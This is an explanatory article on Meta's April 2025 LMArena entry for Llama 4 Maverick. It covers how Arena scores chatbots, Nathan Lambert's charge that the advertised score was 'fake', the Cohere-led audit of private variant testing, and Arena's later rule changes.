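# Nathan Lambert's critique of Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena

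## How does LMArena rank chatbots, and what did Meta enter in April 2025?

LMArena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by its users' votes. A group of academics called LMSYS, many of them at UC Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and the company that now runs it shortened the name to Arena in 2026. On 5 April 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a model named Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with a score that ranked second on the site. The score belonged to a different model, a chat-tuned variant that Meta had not released. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the results fake. The argument that followed was about both Meta's conduct and how much such scores are worth.

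### From a vote to a score

A battle, the site's word for one comparison, begins when a user types a prompt. LMArena picks two models, hides their names and shows their answers side by side. The user votes for one of them, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation with both until one seems better. The site reveals the names after the vote. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site picks a new pair of models after each vote.

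LMArena doesn't tell voters what counts as a good answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper describing the site's method, its makers Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained that they had voters compare answers rather than score them because a large crowd of strangers cannot share one grading rubric. They filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or company, since a chatbot that identifies itself spoils the blind test. In the roughly 240,000 votes they had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters decided after a single exchange, which gave them little to judge by. Still, the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

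LMArena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. The method adjusts for the strength of each chatbot's opponents, whereas simply counting wins would overrate a chatbot that had mostly faced weak ones. It gives every chatbot one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers. A program then searches for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the chatbots at once, it can rank two that have never been compared directly, through the opponents they have in common.

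On the scale that LMArena publishes, with A and B standing for the two models' Arena scores, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

This is the Elo formula used in chess. LMArena first used Elo ratings, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from that December, explains why the site switched. An Elo rating changes after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits a chess player who is improving. A chatbot with fixed parameters does not improve between games, so the order of its battles should not matter, and a single fit to the whole history gives more stable ratings. Meta was still using the term "ELO" in 2025.

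*GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on a similar voting platform, works through an example with scores of 1200 and 1100. The exponent is (1100 − 1200)/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of battles. With a gap of 5 points, the exponent is −0.0125 and the expected win rate is 50.7%, which is nearly even.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
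|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 150 points | 70% |
| 200 points | 76% |

("Share of votes" hides a small convention here: LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.)

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1417 means nothing without the other models' scores. The formula also doesn't account for why people voted as they did, so a model can gain the same 100 points by being right more often or by being more pleasant to read.

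The method also assumes that each entry on the list is one unchanging model. In 2023, LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and scored them separately. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS was not sure that differences between the models explained the gap, because the site's users might have changed between the two periods and the March version had never been compared with the newer models. It put the March version back online to collect more votes. So well before Llama 4, LMSYS knew that two versions of a model could score quite differently and that each needed its own score.

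Every score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which battles took place, and a new model with few votes has a wide one. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues published, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. This is generous, because a model drops a place only when another is clearly better, and several models can share a rank. Arena now ranks models by score instead and shows each model's best and worst plausible rank next to its position.

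### Why second place was worth having

By early 2025 this was the ranking people usually quoted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, called it the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence on the press, the industry and academic research. The audit was led by researchers at Cohere, a company that enters its own models on LMArena. The description is more convincing because it comes from critics of the site.

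LMArena appealed to people partly because older tests had become less useful. Most were fixed sets of questions, often multiple choice, and such questions tend to leak into the text that models learn from. They are also very unlike what people ask a chatbot to do. LMArena's users bring new questions every day, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who documents new models on his website, said in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) that people respected LMArena more than any other general benchmark "because all of the other ones suck".

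The laboratories seemed to compete hard for first place. Singh and colleagues report that in one week of November 2024, a Google Gemini model took the lead on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top.

Meta had another reason to want a high ranking. Its models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. In the data that Singh and colleagues gathered, companies that keep their weights private tended to score higher, so an open model from any company would have made news by placing second. Meta was also under pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight model had attracted wide attention a few months earlier. The Verge cited a report in The Information that Meta had delayed the Llama 4 launch several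 times because the model fell short of internal expectations.

### The announcement

Meta released two models that Saturday, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, according to Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*. Companies don't usually release major AI models on a Saturday. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered "That's when it was ready" when someone asked about the timing.

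Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes three models. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of a word), so it takes less computation to run than its size suggests. Scout also uses 17 billion per token, out of a total of 109 billion. The third model, Behemoth, has nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training, but Meta had already trained Maverick in part to match its outputs.

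Meta's announcement opens with five bullet points. In the third, Meta claims that Maverick beats OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and has the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score therefore belongs to a different version from the one described in the rest of the bullet, and only the word "with" connects the two. In the fifth bullet, Meta invites readers to download Maverick today. Nothing in the third bullet indicates that the experimental version is missing from the download. A shorter launch post, which Willison reproduced, has the same line about the score.

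Meta made a second disclosure in fine print. The Verge, crediting TechCrunch with the discovery, reported that Meta's materials described the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality". Both disclosures were accurate, but neither plainly stated that this version was a separate model. Readers had to notice the word "experimental" and guess that it meant one.

On release day, Willison (2025), who reads such announcements for a living, wrote in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added a correction saying that he had missed the wording about an experimental version. He told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him, but that the score was now "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models'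 documentation that shares its name with Meta's post, lists the 1417 score among "marketing-facing claims", separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

### The model that people could download

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that by 7 April several testers had found that Maverick did noticeably worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also credits attentive testers with discovering that the model in the arena was not the one Meta had published.

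Poor answers from the released model would not alone have proved that the LMArena entry was a different model, because several hosting companies served the models badly in the first days. When Willison asked Scout for a summary through one such service, he got pages of looping nonsense. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on implementations that still needed to settle. That was a fair point about the hosting, but it could not explain the LMArena score, because the model entered there was different. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel confirmed to The Verge that the entry, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a chat-optimised version the company had experimented with. Below, "the experimental Maverick" means this entry, and "the released Maverick" means the model Meta published on 5 April.

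LMArena responded on X two days after the release (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to tighten its rules. It also let outsiders judge for themselves by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and promising to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

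The Decoder reported that the model's answers in the battles were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, and that the model fell from second place to fifth when LMArena switched on its statistical correction for length and formatting. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a review of the release on the forum LessWrong, calls the model's score of 1417 the strongest evidence in Llama 4's favour. But when the reviewer read the answers behind that score, he found them "absurdedly obnoxious and bad".

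LMArena added the released Maverick to its ranking within days, and The Decoder reported on 12 April that it was in 32nd place. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues had published, this rank meant that 31 models were clearly ahead of it. The Decoder advised against reading too much into the exact rank, because score differences were often marginal and some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic.

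The expected share of votes therefore depends on the gap in score, not directly on the fall of thirty places. The gap here is approximate, because LMArena refits its scores as new votes and models come in, and the experimental Maverick's 1417 dates from a week earlier. If the released Maverick scored 100 points lower, at 1317, the formula would give the experimental version about 64% of the votes in battles between the two. If the gap were 150 points, the share would be about 70%.

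## What did Lambert accuse Meta of, and was he right?

In April 2025 Lambert was training open language models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle whose Olmo and Tülu models compete with Meta's. He left in 2026 and has founded an AI laboratory whose work is still private, according to his biography on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

Lambert both competed with Meta and relied on it. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* (2026), he recalls that the aim of Tülu 3 was to beat Meta at post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, while starting from Meta's Llama 3 base model. Readers may want to discount his tone a little for that reason, but his main charge doesn't depend on his authority because it rests on a sentence in Meta's announcement.

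### The charge

Lambert's *Did Meta just push the panic button?* appeared on 7 April 2025, two days after the release. Most of the post is about the odd Saturday launch, a restrictive licence, and models too big for the hobbyists and academics who had built on earlier Llamas. Only a few sentences discuss LMArena. Lambert remarked that many people had found Llama 4 behaving very differently there than elsewhere, quoted Meta's line about an "experimental chat version", and commented, "Sneaky." He then wrote "The results below are fake", pasted in the chart Meta had used to promote the score, and told readers to look at the fine print at the bottom. He was therefore calling that chart fake, not Llama 4's scores in general.

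Those few sentences contain several claims:

- The headline score came from a different model from the one Meta released.
- Withholding that model was a "major slight" to Meta's community, because Meta had built its marketing on it.
- Many open models tuned to do well on LMArena have lost ability in mathematics or coding.
- The experimental Maverick was ruining the release's technical reputation, because its character was "juvenile".

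Lambert's claim about mathematics and coding described other open models he had seen. His only comment on Meta's models was that "we'll see where the released models land".

Lambert also conceded that the released Maverick was "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, and that the models' evaluation scores were solid. He suspected that faulty hosting explained some of the strangest bad results. He never alleged that Meta had trained its models on the test questions. That accusation was circulating at the same time, and people have since tended to group it with his.

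### Did he object to the tuning or to the swap?

A year earlier, Lambert had been far less concerned about crowd-pleasing models. After Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, some people complained that it had "gamed" LMArena with a personality that voters liked. In *ChatBotArena*, Lambert (2024) found the complaint "funny". He reasoned that Meta's business is keeping people engaged on its apps, so it should build models that people enjoy talking to, and those models should do well on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

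This is consistent with his main charge in 2025, because Meta had released the Llama 3 model that voters liked, and anyone who liked its personality could use it. In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* (2025), an interview he gave after the Llama 4 release, Lambert stated his objection without mentioning style. He said Meta calls its models open but had highlighted a result from a model it had not released. "You have to talk about the models that you actually released," he said. He thought whoever had approved this deserved to lose their job.

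In the April post, Lambert also shows some dislike of tuning itself, in his warning about mathematics and code and in the word "juvenile". This is compatible with his 2024 defence of Llama 3, since tuning for charm may be a sensible choice for Meta and still have drawbacks. But in that defence he assumed that pleasing LMArena's voters and pleasing Meta's customers were much the same thing, and Mark Zuckerberg has since denied it. In an interview of 29 April 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*), Zuckerberg said that optimising too much for tests of this sort had "led us astray" and had not produced the best product or the most usage for Meta AI, the company's assistant. If he is right, Lambert was too generous to Llama 3 in 2024. Lambert's complaint about Llama 4 is unaffected, because swapping one model for another would mislead people however good the voters'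 judgement was.

### How the experimental Maverick won its votes

Meta confirmed that the score came from a different model. That model's emoticon-filled answers in the battles LMArena published give some idea of how different it was, as does its fall to fifth place under style control, which corrects for length and formatting.

With style control, the Bradley-Terry fit estimates both each model's strength and how much extra length or formatting shifts a vote, whichever model wrote the answer. The resulting score estimates how a model would do if both answers looked alike. The experimental Maverick still ranked fifth with style control, a very good result for an open model, so length and formatting explain only part of its success.

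Arena then extended the method to emoji and tone. Its researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. When they controlled for tone and emoji count, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate that a 100-point lead in Arena score would predict. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative.

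These figures don't prove that cheerfulness earned the votes. The researchers warned that their analysis was observational and that positive answers might also be better answers. If so, the correction takes away some credit that a model deserved, because the data can't fully distinguish a chatbot that is both friendly and right from one that is only friendly.

Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* (2025) gives a less flattering account of the battles. Its reporter read through the results and was baffled that users consistently preferred answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". If wrong answers often won, voters were overlooking errors as well as tolerating verbosity. But this is one journalist's impression, without a count of the errors, and people who skim 2,000 conversations tend to remember the worst answers.

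Nobody outside Meta could tell whether the tuning had made the model worse at mathematics or code. Outsiders could use the experimental Maverick only through LMArena, where votes on code record which answer users preferred, not whether the program runs. The errors that Beebom's reporter noticed are a hint at most, because the released Maverick might have made the same ones. A proper test would give both versions the same problems, and only Meta had both. Lambert's warning therefore remains a reasonable suspicion about this model, which is roughly how he put it.

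### How good was the released Maverick?

Independent tests of the downloadable model, Maverick, mostly support Lambert's view that it was solid. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models, combines the results of seven tests into an index. On 7 April, as The Decoder reported, Maverick scored 49 on this index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and four behind the latest version of DeepSeek's V3. It had no marked weakness in reasoning, coding or mathematics. It was also cheap to run, because it uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's model. Hosting companies charged as little as a tenth of the price of GPT-4o.

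Two days later Artificial Analysis changed how it marked multiple-choice questions and began to accept replies in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick's score rose by one point, while the smaller Scout's rose from 36 to 43. Much of Scout's initial shortfall was apparently due to how it phrased its answers. Lambert was sensible not to read too much into the first weekend's scores.

These results are a little less impressive than those Meta announced. Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o across a broad range of benchmarks, but on this index the two were about level. Roughly matching GPT-4o at a fraction of the price would still have been a respectable claim to advertise.

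The Llama 4 models did poorly on long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can keep track of what happened in a story, when it happened, and which characters know about it. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3, which Meta had released the previous December. Meta had advertised that Maverick could take in a million tokens at once and Scout ten million. Hosting faults may account for some of the gap with Gemini, as Lambert suspected, but probably not all of it, since it is more than sixty percentage points.

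Lambert claimed that the experimental Maverick was the version ruining the release's reputation. His argument was decent: the chatty version was the easiest to find and talk to, which meant that many specialists first encountered Llama 4 in the style they liked least, though voters had ranked that style second. But the released models were the ones that failed on long stories and produced the looping nonsense that some early users got from hosting services. The experimental version did some of the damage, but Lambert probably gave it too much of the blame.

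### Meta's answers

Meta had a case, because it had disclosed the experimental version, though not prominently, and LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what it did, as The Verge pointed out. Heise agreed that testing customised models was allowed and that Meta had labelled this one correctly, but added that Meta had nowhere stated that the result did not apply to the free model. LMArena's rebuke was also about clarity, and LMArena more or less conceded that its policy could be read in more than one way when it complained about Meta's "interpretation" of it.

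Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version "also performs well on LMArena". The word "also" makes the high score sound unplanned. She added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise it.

Zuckerberg's account three weeks later sounds much more deliberate. When Patel mentioned that the released Maverick ranked 35th, Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The released version, which he called "the pure model", had no tuning for that. He was arguing that such rankings are easy to game, and he pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model, was not near the top either.

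That is a fair criticism of LMArena, and Lambert might well agree with it. But it is a strange defence of the launch, because if a high LMArena score is such a poor measure of a model, Meta had no good reason to include one among its five headline claims on 5 April.

"Pure" also needs some qualification. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an account of the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Llama 4's training included direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and pushes it towards the preferred one. So the released Maverick had learned from preferences too. Zuckerberg's remark makes sense only if he meant that nobody had tuned it for LMArena in particular, as he probably did.

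Lambert's description of the work as "relatively easy" applied to Meta, which also weakens Gabriel's suggestion that developers could customise the open model for themselves. Lambert had written in 2024 that a shortage of preference data was the defining problem for people aligning models in the open, and Meta had bought more of this data for Llama 2 alone than LMArena had collected in its first year. Even Meta may have needed a few tries, since an audit that Willison quoted found that it had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. A hobbyist with the released weights could not easily reproduce the version that came second. This is the best reason to accept Lambert's charge that Meta slighted the community, because the announcement was aimed at the people who download its models, and they could learn very little from the advertised score about what they would get.

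Meta's firmest denial was of a different accusation, the rumour that it had trained its models on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, responded, "that's simply not true and we would never do that." Training on a test's questions lets a model memorise the answers, so its score no longer measures ability. Lambert had not accused Meta of this, and entering a chat-tuned model on LMArena does not involve it, because users there write their own prompts. Al-Dahle's denial can therefore be true without answering Lambert's charge.

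### LeCun's remark

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Many people took this as a confession that settled the matter.

LeCun's account is weaker evidence than an eyewitness account would be, because he did not lead the Llama 4 team and did not describe having seen the substitution himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* (2026) reports that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving to launch a start-up built on a rival approach, and he considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. In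 the same interview, he called the man who had become his boss inexperienced. None of this makes him wrong, and after more than a decade at Meta he would have heard what colleagues were saying.

It also isn't clear how much LeCun was admitting. If "different models for different benchmarks" meant the experimental Maverick on LMArena and the released one everywhere else, Meta had already confirmed that in April 2025. If he meant that Meta picked a different version for each of several tests, the charge is wider than Lambert's and much more serious, but he named no other test. The scores from Artificial Analysis help a little, because they show that the released Maverick's respectable standing doesn't rest only on Meta's own figures.

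He also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" afterwards, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg's interview with Patel had a much more relaxed tone. His account doesn't establish whether Zuckerberg knew about the substitution beforehand, so Lambert's question of who signed off on it remains unanswered.

### Was "fake" the right word?

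Lambert's claim that the result was fake is not literally true. A fake result would have invented votes, or votes for a model that did not exist. Real users cast these votes without knowing which model they were judging, the entry appeared on LMArena under its own name, and the score did measure how much people liked that entry's answers. LMArena had more reason than anyone to allege fraud, and it said only that Meta should have been clearer.

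Lambert was talking about a chart in an advertisement for Llama 4 Maverick. The result it showed was false for the version of Maverick that people could download, which LMArena's voters ranked about thirty places lower. "Misattributed" would have been more accurate than "fake".

His other word, "sneaky", holds up better, although it is a claim about intent and the evidence on that is mixed. Meta did include the word "experimental", which a company set on plain deception would have left out. But Zuckerberg's talk of tuning a version to reach the top makes it hard to believe that the score was an accident, and Meta's staff must have known that most readers would connect it with the released model. Most likely, Meta wanted the credit for second place and disclosed just enough to be able to point to the disclosure later. Meta could have answered Lambert's main charge in advance by saying in the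 announcement that the 1417 score belonged to a model it was not releasing.

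## Did LMArena's new rules fix the problem?

LMArena already had a rule that should have kept the experimental Maverick off its public ranking. The policy that LMSYS revised on 31 May 2024 limited the ranking to models that other people could use, because they had open weights, were available through a public API (a connection that lets other software call the model), or were offered as a service, as Google's Bard was. For pre-release testing, companies could also run unreleased models on the site under an anonymous label. LMArena would collect votes until the rating settled, share the result only with the company, and take the model down.

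Meta had not released the experimental Maverick, yet LMArena ranked it by name. LMArena did not explain why in its statements. The most likely explanation is another clause in the 2024 policy, which said that if a company released a model during testing, LMArena would switch at once to the process for public models. If Meta treated the chat version and the download as one model called Maverick, the release on 5 April would have qualified both. That would fit LMArena's complaint about Meta's "interpretation" of the policy, but it is a guess. LMArena was also partly responsible, since it published an entry with "Experimental" in its name.

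### What LMArena changed

In the April 2025 statement that Willison copied to his site, LMArena promised to update its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future". But the next version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, kept the same three ways onto the ranking and didn't require the ranked model to match the released one. LMArena started a public list of retired models on 15 June and promised to share all the votes behind the ranking from 1 July, up from 20%. Both changes help outsiders check how the ranking is calculated, but neither would have stopped Meta from entering a model that differed from the one it released.

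Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, contains the rule that addresses Meta's conduct. The rule adds a fourth way to qualify for the ranking, open to models that people can use on LMArena before their general release. The company must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

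| In force | Condition | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 September 2025 | Score marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive | Models tested anonymously and then released |
| By 30 April 2026 | Written confirmation that the early and final models are identical, and removal if they differ | Early releases on LMArena only |
| By 30 April 2026 | General release within two weeks of the score | Early releases on LMArena only |
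| By 30 April 2026 | Arena keeps access to the model for at least 30 days | Early releases on LMArena only |
| By 30 April 2026 | The API stays open for at least 30 days after launch | Publicly released models |

Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these conditions and requires models to be "first-party" and available to the "global public". Arena also dropped a sentence that had let companies choose a system prompt for a public model's test. This prevents a small version of the same trick, because a system prompt telling a model to be chatty can change its answers without retraining.

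If Meta tried to enter the experimental Maverick as an early release today, it would have to release that exact model within two weeks or sign a false statement, which is a real improvement. But the written confirmation doesn't apply to the other three routes, and the newer policy lists Meta AI, the company's assistant, as an example of a public service. Meta could put a chat-tuned Maverick in its assistant, have it ranked as a service, and offer a different Maverick for download. The ranking would be fair, since anyone could talk to the ranked model. But an advertisement that attached its score to the download would mislead people just as the original did, and LMArena's listing rules don't cover advertisements.

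The policy also doesn't explain how Arena would find out that the model it tested differs from the one released. If the weights are open, outsiders can run the released model and compare answers, which is roughly how testers caught Meta. They would have much less evidence if the model were available only through an API.

### Correcting for style

LMArena began correcting for the appeal of long, heavily formatted answers well before Llama 4. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control to explain why some small models ranked surprisingly high. The method measures each answer's length and counts its headers, bold passages and lists. For each of these features, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more when the answers are short. It comes to 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40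 tokens, and 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

The program rescales these differences before adding them to the Bradley-Terry fit. The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for each of the three kinds of formatting. If one rescaled unit is one standard deviation, an answer that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time, an advantage worth roughly 43 points of Arena score. With the correction applied, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

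*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to tone and emoji, and the experimental Maverick lost rank under it. Length still had by far the strongest influence, at 0.238 against 0.029 for a very positive tone. The number of emoji had almost no effect, and if anything a slightly negative one, so the emoji that so many people mocked probably won Meta very few votes by themselves. Correcting for length can be unfair in the same way as correcting for tone. In LMSYS's example, a model that writes out its reasoning may produce answers that are longer and more often correct.

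In April 2025, visitors to LMArena had to switch on style control themselves. It had become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception for the search ranking. If the default had changed before Llama 4, Meta could have advertised fifth place at best, but still with a model that nobody could download.

### The audit and LMArena's reply

Singh and colleagues published their audit at the end of April 2025, a few weeks after Llama 4 launched. They drew on two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models in pre-release testing. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision ranking, for a total of 43.

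Singh and colleagues disclosed that they had an interest in the outcome. The Cohere researchers began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles. Another author was at the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert worked at the time. The team also ran private variants as an experiment, so their count includes Cohere.

LMArena also had a stake in this, and its reply, now on Arena's website, disputes the audit claim by claim. Some of the disagreements mostly disappear on a closer look. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of the site's data, and said open models' share was 40.9%. The audit now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights that are otherwise less open, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The audit also estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena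 didn't really contest that the largest companies got the most, and explained that it showed the best models more often because users want to try them.

The two sides also argued over whether LMArena had an "unstated policy" of letting favoured companies test many variants. LMArena pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a decent answer to the charge of favouritism, but the 2024 policy doesn't mention testing several variants at once, and the audit found no academic laboratory doing it. LMArena effectively conceded the point by promising to state the permission explicitly, which it did in the mid-2025 version of the policy.

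LMArena had a stronger objection to the audit's most quoted number, a 112% gain from training on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of LMArena data, and its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 49.9% with 70%. They measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with a language model as the judge. LMArena correctly objected that no humans voted. Singh and colleagues defend the test by saying that ArenaHard results track the real ranking very closely. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where scores slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%.

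LMArena said that about 70% of each month's prompts were new, which would make the test impossible to predict. The audit found that 7.3% of December 2024's prompts were repeated word for word in January. Both figures can be true, and a company with a large share of the data would have been able to predict more of the repeats. LMArena discards extra copies of its most common prompts before it computes the ranking. It strengthened this filter in July 2025, and the filter then removed around 10% of votes.

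### How much does it help to pick the best of 27?

Selection bias is the upward error that arises when someone measures several noisy scores and reports only the best. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their scores would still have differed by chance. If those chance errors followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average have been about 2.0 standard errors above the true value, or twice the typical chance error in one score.

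The best of several equally good variants will tend to score too high, by an amount that depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.5/√3000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the standard error is a little over 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum in the 2026 policy, it would score about 22 points too high.

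LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough method used here gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. In their audit, Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in the paper still gives an older figure of about 100 points from 10. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the result does depend almost entirely on that choice. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a spread of about 27 points, several times what chance alone produces after 3,000 votes. Variants that really differ in quality could have that spread, but then much of the gain would be genuine.

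The audit's experiment on the live site is more informative. The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. Each was about 20 points either way, and two identical models with margins that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. So the gap was ordinary noise, but a company that can run many copies and keep the best score can exploit that noise, which here was enough to move a model past four others.

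New votes reduce this kind of error. Votes cast after a company has picked its variant are an unbiased sample, because the variant's early luck doesn't affect them. Adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 cuts a 13-point error to about 6, and more votes keep shrinking it. The "preliminary" tag LMArena adopted in September 2025 warns readers in the meantime. LMArena had first proposed a narrower version, which applied to companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel and lasted until 2,000 new votes had come in. The adopted tag covers every model that was tested anonymously before release, but it lasts until there are "enough fresh votes" rather than a fixed number.

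New votes would not have helped with Meta's score. They would have given LMArena a more accurate estimate of how much people liked the experimental Maverick, but readers wanted to know about the released version. Later data show that voters did like the experimental version, so luck can't have accounted for much of its original score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, includes a worked example without style control, based on votes released in July 2025. The experimental Maverick is ninth in it, and at least four of the eight models above it came out after Llama 4.

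In the version of their audit accepted by the NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues describe a company testing 27 variants before "making one model public at the second position". Meta's score became public without the model that earned it. The audit's main proposals were to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. These would have revealed how extensively Meta had tested variants, but would not have made it release the highest-scoring one. LMArena adopted neither proposal, and its 2026 policies still let companies test several variants and see the results privately.

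### Have later entries followed the rules?

Between October 2025 and March 2026, LMArena added five models called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to its text ranking, each with a different date in its name. The "experimental" label, which had caused a scandal with Meta's entry in April 2025, was back six months later with no explanation beside it. Under LMArena's rules, the public should have had some way to use Amazon's models. The changelog doesn't show how each model qualified, so readers can't easily tell whether Amazon offered them elsewhere. This doesn't show that Amazon broke a rule. LMArena could easily fix the gap by showing how each model qualified next to its score.

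Meta returned to LMArena with a model listed under a plain name, Muse Spark. LMArena added it to the text ranking on 9 April 2026 and to the coding ranking on 22 April, then removed it from the coding ranking on 18 June. The changelog doesn't include a reason for the removal. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Companies often replace models, so this sequence isn't suspicious, and nothing in it resembles the Maverick substitution.

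LMArena has become more careful about names. In December 2025 it renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to reflect which variant it had tested. In June 2026 it retired a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus from the vision ranking and listed the finished model as a separate entry on the same day. A label like "Llama-4-Maverick-chat" would have fairly described Meta's entry in 2025 and made it easier for journalists to notice that it was a different model.

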